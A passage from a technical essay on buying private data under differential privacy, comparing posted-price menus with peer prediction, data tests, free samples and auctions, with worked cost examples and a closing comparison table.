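If everyone takes part and δ is one third, this is about 18 cases in 10,000.

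But the average bill is $200,000, the same as with a flat price that everyone accepts. Ghosh and colleagues show that the total would fall towards zero as the population grew if people's privacy costs followed a version of the outcome-based model from *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*. In that model, the required payment per person shrinks with the square of ε, and a larger population allows a smaller ε.

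A more serious weakness is that honesty is best only if other people are honest. If everyone claimed to have the condition, the formula would pay each of them $260, far more than the $20 they could expect from honesty. Nobody would gain by being the only one to tell the truth, and the buyer would again estimate 10,000 cases.

The method also depends on substantial uncertainty about the population. If everyone already believed that either 19% or 21% of people had the condition, a person's own type would barely change her prediction. To make lying unprofitable, the buyer would have to pay people more than $300 in one case and charge them more than $300 in the other.

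Peer prediction could in principle support the $10 and $5 menu. Under the original beliefs, either 10% or 30% of people have the condition. The buyer could set the payment for claiming the condition at −$14 if the share is 10% and $18 if it is 30%, and the payment for denying it at $19 if the share is 10% and −$13 if it is 30%. Honest people with the condition would then expect $10, and honest people without it $5. A person without the condition who claimed it would expect $0, and a person with the condition who denied it would expect to lose $5. The same half of each type would accept as under the verified menu, so the buyer would have to compare each answer with the share among those who accept. This goes beyond what Ghosh and colleagues prove, since their theorem requires nearly everyone to take part. The buyer would also need to know each type's cost distribution and people's beliefs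 about the condition.

### Comparing large datasets

A buyer can compare the share of cases a seller reports with the usual share when the seller has many records, but not when the seller is one person reporting their own condition. Suppose hospitals each sell data on 1,000 patients, and the buyer pays $5 extra for each patient with a certain condition. A hospital that reports 300 cases when it has 200 gains $500. But if about 20% of patients everywhere have the condition, the share in a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a reported share of 30% stands out.

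Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, propose paying each seller according to the mutual information between her dataset and the others', which measures how much the buyer can learn about one from the other. If the others are honest, altering a dataset cannot increase this information on average. The buyer does not have to verify the data, but still needs an agreed model of how the data arise and must verify identities so that nobody submits several datasets.

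*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows a much wider range of data. Its method picks a random value from the other sellers' data and uses the seller's own dataset to predict what share of the other sellers' remaining values are at or below it. The seller's penalty is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over several features if the data are complex. If the buyer knows how likely each possible data distribution is, honesty is exactly optimal when others are honest, and an honest seller does better by submitting more data.

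A simpler version needs no such knowledge. It combines the seller's data with some of the other sellers' data and uses the share in this combined set as the prediction. If the combined set has a records and the comparison set has b, a seller can reduce the expected penalty by at most

¼ · (1/a + 1/b)

by lying. With thousands of records in each set, this is tiny.

In one experiment, a seller doubled a dataset of 500 questions about articles by adding fake ones written by a language model. The average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 real questions, the penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005, so faking was easier to detect in the larger dataset.

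With one record per person, the simpler version can reward lying. If 20% of people have the condition and the buyer adds no other data to a person's record, someone with the condition expects a penalty of about 0.51 for telling the truth and 0.03 for claiming to be healthy. Adding 5,000 other records makes the difference negligible, but only because that person's answer then has almost no effect on the prediction, so the penalty could not offset an extra $5 for claiming the condition. For hospitals, the penalty could support different payments for different kinds of record, but only if their patients are similar, because a specialist clinic with many real cases would look dishonest.

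### Tests after delivery and free samples

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) extends an auction for data of known quality to sellers who may exaggerate the quality of their data. Quality means how precise an estimate the buyer can get from a given number of records. If the buyer wants an average, for example, records that vary less are better. The winning seller delivers the data, and the buyer cancels the contract if the records appear worse than the seller claimed.

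A test that cancelled the contract whenever the measured quality fell below the claim would reject honest sellers about half the time. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test that rejects only clear exaggerations. They prove that a seller can then do nearly as well as possible by slightly understating the quality and raising the price a little to cover the remaining risk of rejection. For well-behaved tests, both adjustments shrink roughly in proportion to √(ln N/N), where N is the number of records. Going from 100 records to 10,000 makes them about seven times smaller.

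This mechanism supports different payments for different levels of quality, but it cannot check a person's type from a single record because one record shows no variation to measure. It also assumes that measured quality approaches true quality as the sample grows, which may not happen if a seller invents data that is too consistent. When a seller fails the test, the buyer pays nothing but keeps the data. An honest person who failed by chance would lose privacy without being paid, which violates Fleischer and Lyu's condition of perfect data privacy.

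Sellers can also show the quality of their data before the purchase. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026), each seller decides how many free records to offer before knowing how good its data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer uses the free records only to judge quality, then chooses a seller by weighing this judgement against the sellers' reported costs. Sellers cannot pick their best records for the sample.

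Sellers can offer free records as a sample of their data. Under some conditions, none of them do, however many sellers there are. A poor sample can lose the sale, and a good one can reduce the payment because the buyer needs fewer records from a high-quality seller. Under other conditions, competition among enough sellers leads all of them to offer the maximum, and the buyer can then pay different amounts for data of different apparent quality. The buyer needs at least two free records from each seller to judge quality this way, because she has to see how much they vary. A person selling information about her own health has only one record, and giving it away as a sample would already reveal her type.

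## Comparing the menu with an auction

When the buyer can verify types, the main alternative to a menu is an auction, in which people bid their costs and the buyer buys from the lowest bidders. The buyer needs to know less about costs in advance than with a menu, because the bids provide that information. But bids can also reveal people's types, so the choice depends partly on how much the buyer would have to pay to prevent that.

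### Ghosh and Roth's two auctions

Ghosh and Roth design one auction for a buyer with an accuracy target and another for a buyer with a fixed budget. For both, they assume that a person loses privacy only if the buyer uses her record, not by bidding.

Suppose the buyer in the running example wants to be within 160 cases of the true count at least two thirds of the time. The first auction works as follows:

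1. Divide the permitted error by ½ + ln 3, or about 1.6, to get the number of people to leave out, which is 100.
2. Set ε to 1 divided by that number, or 0.01.
3. Ask everyone for their v, and buy from the 9,900 people who report the lowest values.
4. Pay each seller ε times the lowest v among the people left out.
5. Count the cases among the sellers, add half the number of people left out, and add Laplace noise of scale 100.

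The last step adds 50 cases, on the guess that half of the people left out have the condition. This guess can be wrong by at most 50. The noise exceeds 100 · ln 3, or about 110, a third of the time. Adding 50 and 110 gives the permitted error of 160.

As in a reverse second-price auction, a seller's report affects only whether she sells, not her price, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

The 100 highest values of v start at about $190, so each seller receives about $1.90 and the buyer pays about $18,800 in total. In effect, the buyer has found the flat price that 99% of people accept, and can afford it because ε is so small. But the people left out all have the condition, and they revealed this in their bids without being paid.

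With a fixed budget B, the buyer finds the largest number of sellers, k, whose costs it can cover. The buyer adds less noise when it leaves out fewer people, so each extra seller increases the privacy loss of all the others. If the buyer buys from k people, ε is 1/(n − k), and the kth-lowest privacy cost at that ε must be at most B/k. Each seller receives B/k or the cost of the first person left out, whichever is smaller, so the total payment never exceeds B. With $30,000, the buyer gets about 9,935 records at $2.98 each, and the error is at most about 104 cases with probability two thirds.

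Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction in a certain class is more accurate than these for a given budget or buys a required number of records for less. The auctions in this class are truthful and individually rational, buy the same amount of privacy from every seller, and are envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's payment and privacy loss to her own.

The menu costs about the same as the auction in this example. Fleischer and Lyu's settings for an error of 160 give an acceptance rate of 70%, an ε of 0.031 and an expected cost of about $18,200. If the buyer instead raised the acceptance rate to 100%, about $8,200 would be enough.

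The menu is much cheaper if a few people have extremely high costs. With the heavy-tailed distribution F(v) = v/(v + median), and the same medians of $100 and $50, the auction pays 9,900 people about $60 each, or roughly $590,000. The menu with an acceptance rate of 0.70 costs about $30,000, because it doesn't have to attract the 30% of each type with the highest costs.

### Why the menu can buy from only half

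Ghosh and Roth leave out so few people because, as they prove, a buyer who leaves out many cannot get an accurate estimate. For an estimate to be within αn/4 of the true count at least two thirds of the time, at least (1 − α)n people must each have a privacy loss of at least 1/(αn). For an error of 92 cases, αn is 368, so at least 9,632 people must each have a privacy loss of at least 1/368. Yet the menu with c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 has an error bound of 92 and buys only about 5,000 records.

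To see why the bound holds, suppose that more than 368 people had smaller privacy losses. At least 184 of them would have the same type. If 184 of these people switched type, the true count would change by 184, but the probability of any set of estimates would change by a factor of at most e^(184/368), or 1.65. The estimate was within 92 of the old count at least two thirds of the time, so it would still be within 92 of the old count at least 40% of the time. It would therefore miss the new count by more than 92 at least 40% of the time, which exceeds the one third allowed.

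The menu does not contradict this result, because Ghosh and Roth require accuracy for every combination of types and costs, and they allow for randomness only from the buyer. If everyone's v happened to be above $200, nobody would accept the menu, and the estimate would be about zero even if everyone had the condition. Fleischer and Lyu can ignore this case because they assume known cost distributions and require accuracy only over random draws from them.

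If a person's cost counts as part of the randomness, the menu uses everyone's data in the sense that matters for the bound. Ghosh and Roth point out that random sampling causes some privacy loss to everyone who might be selected. Before costs are drawn, each of the 10,000 people has a 50% chance of selling. Changing one person's type and redrawing her cost can change the probability of an estimate by a factor of up to 0.5 + 0.5 · e^0.1, which corresponds to a privacy level of about 0.051, well above 1/368.

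Random selection and the menu differ in whom the buyer has to pay. If the buyer selects people at random, they all have to accept the risk before the draw. Under the menu, a person already knows her cost when she decides, so she knows that the buyer will not use her record if she refuses.

### Buying from the lowest virtual costs

A buyer who knows the cost distributions can design an auction that minimises the expected bill. As with random prices, the expected payment to a person equals the average of her virtual cost, v + F(v)/f(v), counted as zero when she doesn't sell. The buyer therefore minimises the expected bill for a fixed number of records by buying from the people with the lowest virtual costs, provided virtual costs rise with actual costs.

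The people with the lowest virtual costs do not always have the lowest actual costs. Suppose Ann's cost is uniform between $0 and $100, and Beth's is uniform between $40 and $100. Ann's virtual cost is twice her cost, while Beth's is twice her cost minus $40. If Ann's cost is $50 and Beth's is $60, their virtual costs are $100 and $80, so the buyer chooses Beth. She receives $70, the highest cost at which she would still have won. Favouring Beth puts more pressure on Ann to accept a low price, which saves the buyer money on average.

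Everyone of the same type has the same cost distribution. If virtual costs rise with actual costs, which Fleischer and Lyu call the anti-regular case and most other papers call regular, the best auction for w records buys from the w people with the lowest costs and pays each of them the (w + 1)th lowest cost.

### Why the menu costs at most twice as much

Fleischer and Lyu compare the menu with auctions run by an imaginary buyer who knows everyone's type and has no privacy requirements. The buyer holds a separate auction for each type and buys data from exactly a share c of the people of that type, so the sample is representative and as large as the menu's expected sample. This buyer would already know how many people have the condition, so the auctions are only a benchmark for cost.

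Consider one type with n people, from whom the buyer wants w = cn records. Since ε multiplies every payment, it can be left out of the comparison. The proof has four steps:

1. The menu's threshold is α, and each person's cost is at or below it with probability w/n. The menu therefore attracts w sellers on average and has an expected bill of wα.
2. The benchmark auction pays each of its w sellers the (w + 1)th-lowest cost.
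3. The number of people with costs at or below α has a binomial distribution with mean w. When the mean of a binomial distribution is a whole number, it is also the median. With probability at least one half, then, no more than w people have costs at or below α, and the (w + 1)th-lowest cost is above α.
4. Since costs are never negative, the (w + 1)th-lowest cost averages at least α/2. The auction's expected bill is therefore at least wα/2, half of the menu's.

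The same holds for every type, so the menu's total expected bill is at most twice the benchmark.

The second step holds in the regular case because this is the cheapest truthful auction. It also holds for any cost distribution if the auction has to be envy-free, since all sellers must then receive the same price. Suppose that price, p, were below the (w + 1)th-lowest cost, and raise one seller's cost to an amount between the two. She can no longer sell, because the buyer would have to pay her more than p, and she could have earned that higher price before by exaggerating her cost. The buyer must replace her with someone whose cost is at least the (w + 1)th lowest, and pay that person enough to cover it. The original seller would envy her replacement, so the auction is not envy-free.

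### When the factor of two matters

With uniformly distributed costs, the menu is slightly cheaper than the auctions. To buy 4,000 of the 8,000 records of people without the condition, the menu uses a threshold of $50 per unit of privacy loss, while the average auction price is $50.01. For both types together, at ε = 0.1, the menu costs $30,000 and the auctions cost about $30,007.

The difference is larger in small groups. When a buyer wants one record from two people without the condition, the menu's threshold is still $50, but the auction pays the higher of the two costs, which averages $66.67. For the extra $16.67, the buyer always gets exactly one record, whereas the menu buys none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

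In the regular case, the menu never costs more than the benchmark. *Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* (Balkanski and Hartline, 2015) shows that if a truthful scheme buys from a person with probability q, its expected payment is at least q times the posted price she would accept with probability q. This is because expected payments equal expected virtual costs, and a posted price leads to a purchase exactly when virtual costs are lowest. The benchmark auction buys from each person of a given type with probability c, so it cannot cost less than the menu's posted payment.

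The factor of two therefore matters only for irregular distributions. The ratio approaches two when just under the required share of people have costs near zero and the rest have costs close to the threshold. Suppose 49.99% of people without the condition have a v near zero and the others have a v spread very narrowly around $50. To attract half of them, the menu must pay about $5 each at ε = 0.1, for a total of $20,000. In the envy-free auction, the price is almost nothing when more than 4,000 people have costs near zero, which happens slightly less than half the time. Otherwise the price is about $5, so the auction costs about $10,200 on average.

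A buyer who knows this distribution can avoid the extra expense by choosing an acceptance rate of 0.49 instead of 0.5. The payment to people without the condition then falls from $5 to almost nothing, and the buyer loses only about 80 of their records.

The buyer could also keep the rate at 0.5 by mixing two payments. If the buyer offered $5 to a random two in 10,000 people and almost nothing to the rest, half of all the people would accept on average, and the $5 offers would add only about $8 to the total. Fleischer and Lyu mix payments only when no single payment gives the right rate, for example when costs take exactly two values. Their privacy guarantee would again require that the buyer not know which offer each person refused.

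### The bound for irregular costs

Without the envy-free condition, an auction can use similar randomisation to save money. When virtual costs do not always rise with cost, the optimal auction averages them over certain ranges of cost, a step called ironing. Everyone whose cost falls in the same range has the same priority, and the buyer chooses among them at random if it doesn't need them all.

Fleischer and Lyu prove that the menu then costs at most 2r times as much as the optimal auction, where r is an upper bound on the ratio between the top and bottom of any ironed range. If the only such range runs from $40 to $60, r is 1.5 and the menu costs at most three times as much.

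The proof compares the auction's payments with the (w + 1)th-lowest cost. If this cost lies outside every ironed range, each seller receives that amount, as before. If it lies in an ironed range from a to b, the buyer pays at least a per record on average. Since a is at least b/r, this average is at least 1/r times the (w + 1)th-lowest cost. The remaining factor of two comes from the earlier argument.

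This bound is weak when a range starts near zero. In the example with two clusters, the ironed range runs from almost nothing to about $50, so r is very large. The optimal auction would cost about $200, compared with $20,000 for the menu with a single payment. Clusters like these are plausible because some laboratory experiments have found privacy valuations bunched at both extremes. A buyer should therefore check how sharply the payments rise around the planned acceptance rate before publishing the menu.

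### Different privacy levels for different sellers

So far, every seller has had the same privacy level. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) lets this level depend on the reported costs. People report their v, and the buyer uses all the reports to choose each person's privacy loss εᵢ, the weight of her data and her payment. People also benefit from an accurate estimate, for example because it leads to better medical treatment.

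The buyer wants to minimise the sum of the squared error and the payments. If φᵢ is a person's virtual cost and σ² is the variance of people's data, this means choosing the privacy losses that minimise

(n + 1) · (2 + σ² · Σ εᵢ²)/(Σ εᵢ)² + Σ φᵢ · εᵢ.

The first term is the error from privacy noise and sampling. It is multiplied by n + 1 because a smaller error benefits the buyer and all n people, who will accept lower payments in return.

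The optimal solution has a cutoff λ. A person whose virtual cost φᵢ is above λ has no privacy loss, and the buyer ignores her data. If φᵢ is below λ, her privacy loss and the weight of her data are both proportional to λ − φᵢ. For example, if the cutoff is $100 and three people have virtual costs of $20, $60 and $120, their data get weights of two thirds, one third and zero. To find the cutoff, the buyer sorts people by virtual cost, works out the best cutoff for each possible number of sellers, and chooses the one with the lowest total.

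The buyer may give some people more privacy than they require. Suppose 9,900 people will accept an ε of at most 0.01, and 100 will accept an ε of 1. If the buyer used each person's full allowance, those 100 people would have about half the total weight. For a condition that affects 20% of people, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points. Giving everyone an ε of 0.01 and equal weight would reduce it to about 1.5 points.

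Fallah and colleagues assume that people's costs are unrelated to their data. Reports then reveal nothing about a person's type, and the revelation principle holds. Neither is true in the running example. A buyer who doesn't know people's types has to calculate virtual costs from the cost distribution for the whole population. These virtual costs jump from $200 to $1,000 at a v of $100, so with any cutoff in that gap, the buyer ignores everyone with a v above $100. People with and without the condition have the same distribution of costs below that point, so the weighted estimate is 11.1%, as biased as the estimate from a flat price of $5.

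### Choosing between whole datasets

Hospitals and companies can also compete to sell datasets. When the buyer knows the quality of each dataset, Hu and colleagues recommend a second-score auction. They measure quality by a number V, defined so that n records give a mean squared error of V/n. A smaller V therefore means more informative records. The auction has four steps:

1. Each seller bids a price per record, p.
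2. The buyer gives each seller a score of p · V, the price per unit of information, and selects the lowest.
3. The winner receives the second-lowest score divided by her own V for each record.
4. The buyer purchases √β · V/√s records, where s is the second-lowest score and β is the value in dollars of reducing the squared error by one unit.

Suppose one hospital has a cost of $6 per record and a V of 2, and another has a cost of $4 and a V of 4. Their scores are $12 and $16, so the first hospital wins with the lower score, even though its records are more expensive. It receives $16/2 = $8 per record. If β is $1 million, the buyer purchases 500 records for $4,000, and the remaining error is equivalent to a $4,000 loss.

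Neither the price nor the quantity depends on the winner's bid, so bidding honestly is a dominant strategy. A buyer who knew the first hospital's cost could have bought 577 records at $6 each, for a total loss of about $6,930 instead of $8,000. This difference shrinks as the two scores get closer.

This auction requires the quality of the data to be known or statistically tested, and it assumes that every seller's data can be used to answer the buyer's question. It would not correct the bias if the cheapest hospital had unusually healthy patients.

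### Posted prices under a budget

Because acceptances are random, a menu with an expected bill of $30,000 can cost more. Balkanski and Hartline study this problem for a buyer who assigns a value to each seller and wants the highest total value. They prove that if costs are regular and the budget only has to hold on average, posting a price to each person is optimal, so an auction cannot do better.

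With a strict budget, the buyer can post the same prices until the money runs out. Let k be the budget divided by the highest price. If the buyer approaches people in order of value per dollar, the expected value is at least

(1 − 1/√(2πk)) · (1 − 1/k)

times that of the best scheme that meets the budget only on average. In the running example, the highest payment is $10 and k is 3,000, so the guarantee is about 99.2%.

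A buyer who doesn't know people's types cannot approach them in that order. Balkanski and Hartline's second result covers people who arrive in any order. The buyer sets prices for a slightly smaller budget to leave a margin. With k = 3,000, this method guarantees about 85% of the best value.

In practice, a data buyer can do much better than this guarantee. With exact payments, the menu's bill has a standard deviation of only about $316. Lowering the acceptance rate from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces the expected bill to about $28,800. If about 2,000 people have the condition, the bill then exceeds $30,000 less than once in 10,000 purchases. A larger risk is that the condition is more common than the buyer expected, because each additional case adds about $2.40 to the bill.

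These results assume that the buyer has no other use for the money. In *From Welfare to Utility*, Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026) consider a buyer who can keep any unspent money. This buyer should never offer a price at which the virtual cost exceeds the value of the record. If a record is worth $8 and privacy costs are uniform between $0 and $10, the virtual cost is twice the actual cost, so the buyer should offer at most $4. The paper also corrects an error in one of Balkanski and Hartline's lemmas, but the error doesn't affect the main theorem.

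When costs are regular and the budget only has to hold on average, posted prices are again optimal. When the budget is strict, Eden and colleagues' method for posting prices achieves at least a fifth of the best possible gain, however large individual prices are relative to the budget.

They also show that this buyer needs to know something about costs. Suppose a record is worth $1 and its cost could be anything up to $1. To guarantee a fixed share of the possible gain at every cost, the buyer would have to make the chance of a purchase at each cost exceed the average chance at higher costs by a fixed amount. As the cost fell from $1, the chance would eventually have to rise above 100%.

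If the buyer only wants to maximise the value of what it buys, posted prices can work without a known distribution. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) gives a method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best value when people arrive in random order, even if each additional purchase adds less than the last. *Repeated Descent* (2026) notes that this fraction is very small. It also extends such guarantees to buyers for whom an extra purchase can reduce the total value. Neither result requires the sellers to be representative, so a data buyer would still have to deal with selection bias.

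### Collusion and the overall comparison

Groups of bidders can manipulate an auction more easily than a menu. In Ghosh and Roth's auction for an error of 160, the 100 people left out set the price for everyone else. If they all agreed to report a v of $1,000, each seller would receive $10 instead of $1.90, and the bill would rise from $18,800 to $99,000. The 100 people would lose nothing, and the sellers could share the extra money with them. The fixed-budget auction limits the damage because the bill cannot exceed B.

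Fleischer and Lyu note that posted prices resist collusion because no one's response changes anyone else's payment. A group could still bias the estimate by agreeing to refuse the offers, but each member who would otherwise have sold would lose her gain from selling.

The table compares the menu with three kinds of auction for individual records.

| | Type-dependent menu | Ghosh and Roth's auctions | Separate auction for each type | Fallah and colleagues' mechanism |
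|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must know | Cost distribution for each type | Nothing about costs | Everyone's type, and cost distributions if costs may be irregular | Cost distributions, with costs unrelated to type |
| What people disclose | Acceptance or refusal, and sellers' types | Everyone's cost, and sellers' types | Everyone's cost | Everyone's cost, and sellers' data |
| Number of records | Uncertain | Fixed with an accuracy target, uncertain with a budget | Fixed | Uncertain |
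| Total bill | Uncertain, but predictable if the number of cases is known | Uncertain with an accuracy target, capped with a budget | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Effect of collusion on payments | None | People left out can raise the price | People left out can raise the price | Bids can change other people's payments |
| Cost | $30,000 for half of each type, or $18,200 for an error of 160 | $18,800 for an error of 160 | $30,007 for half of each type | Lowest sum of error and payments if its assumptions hold |
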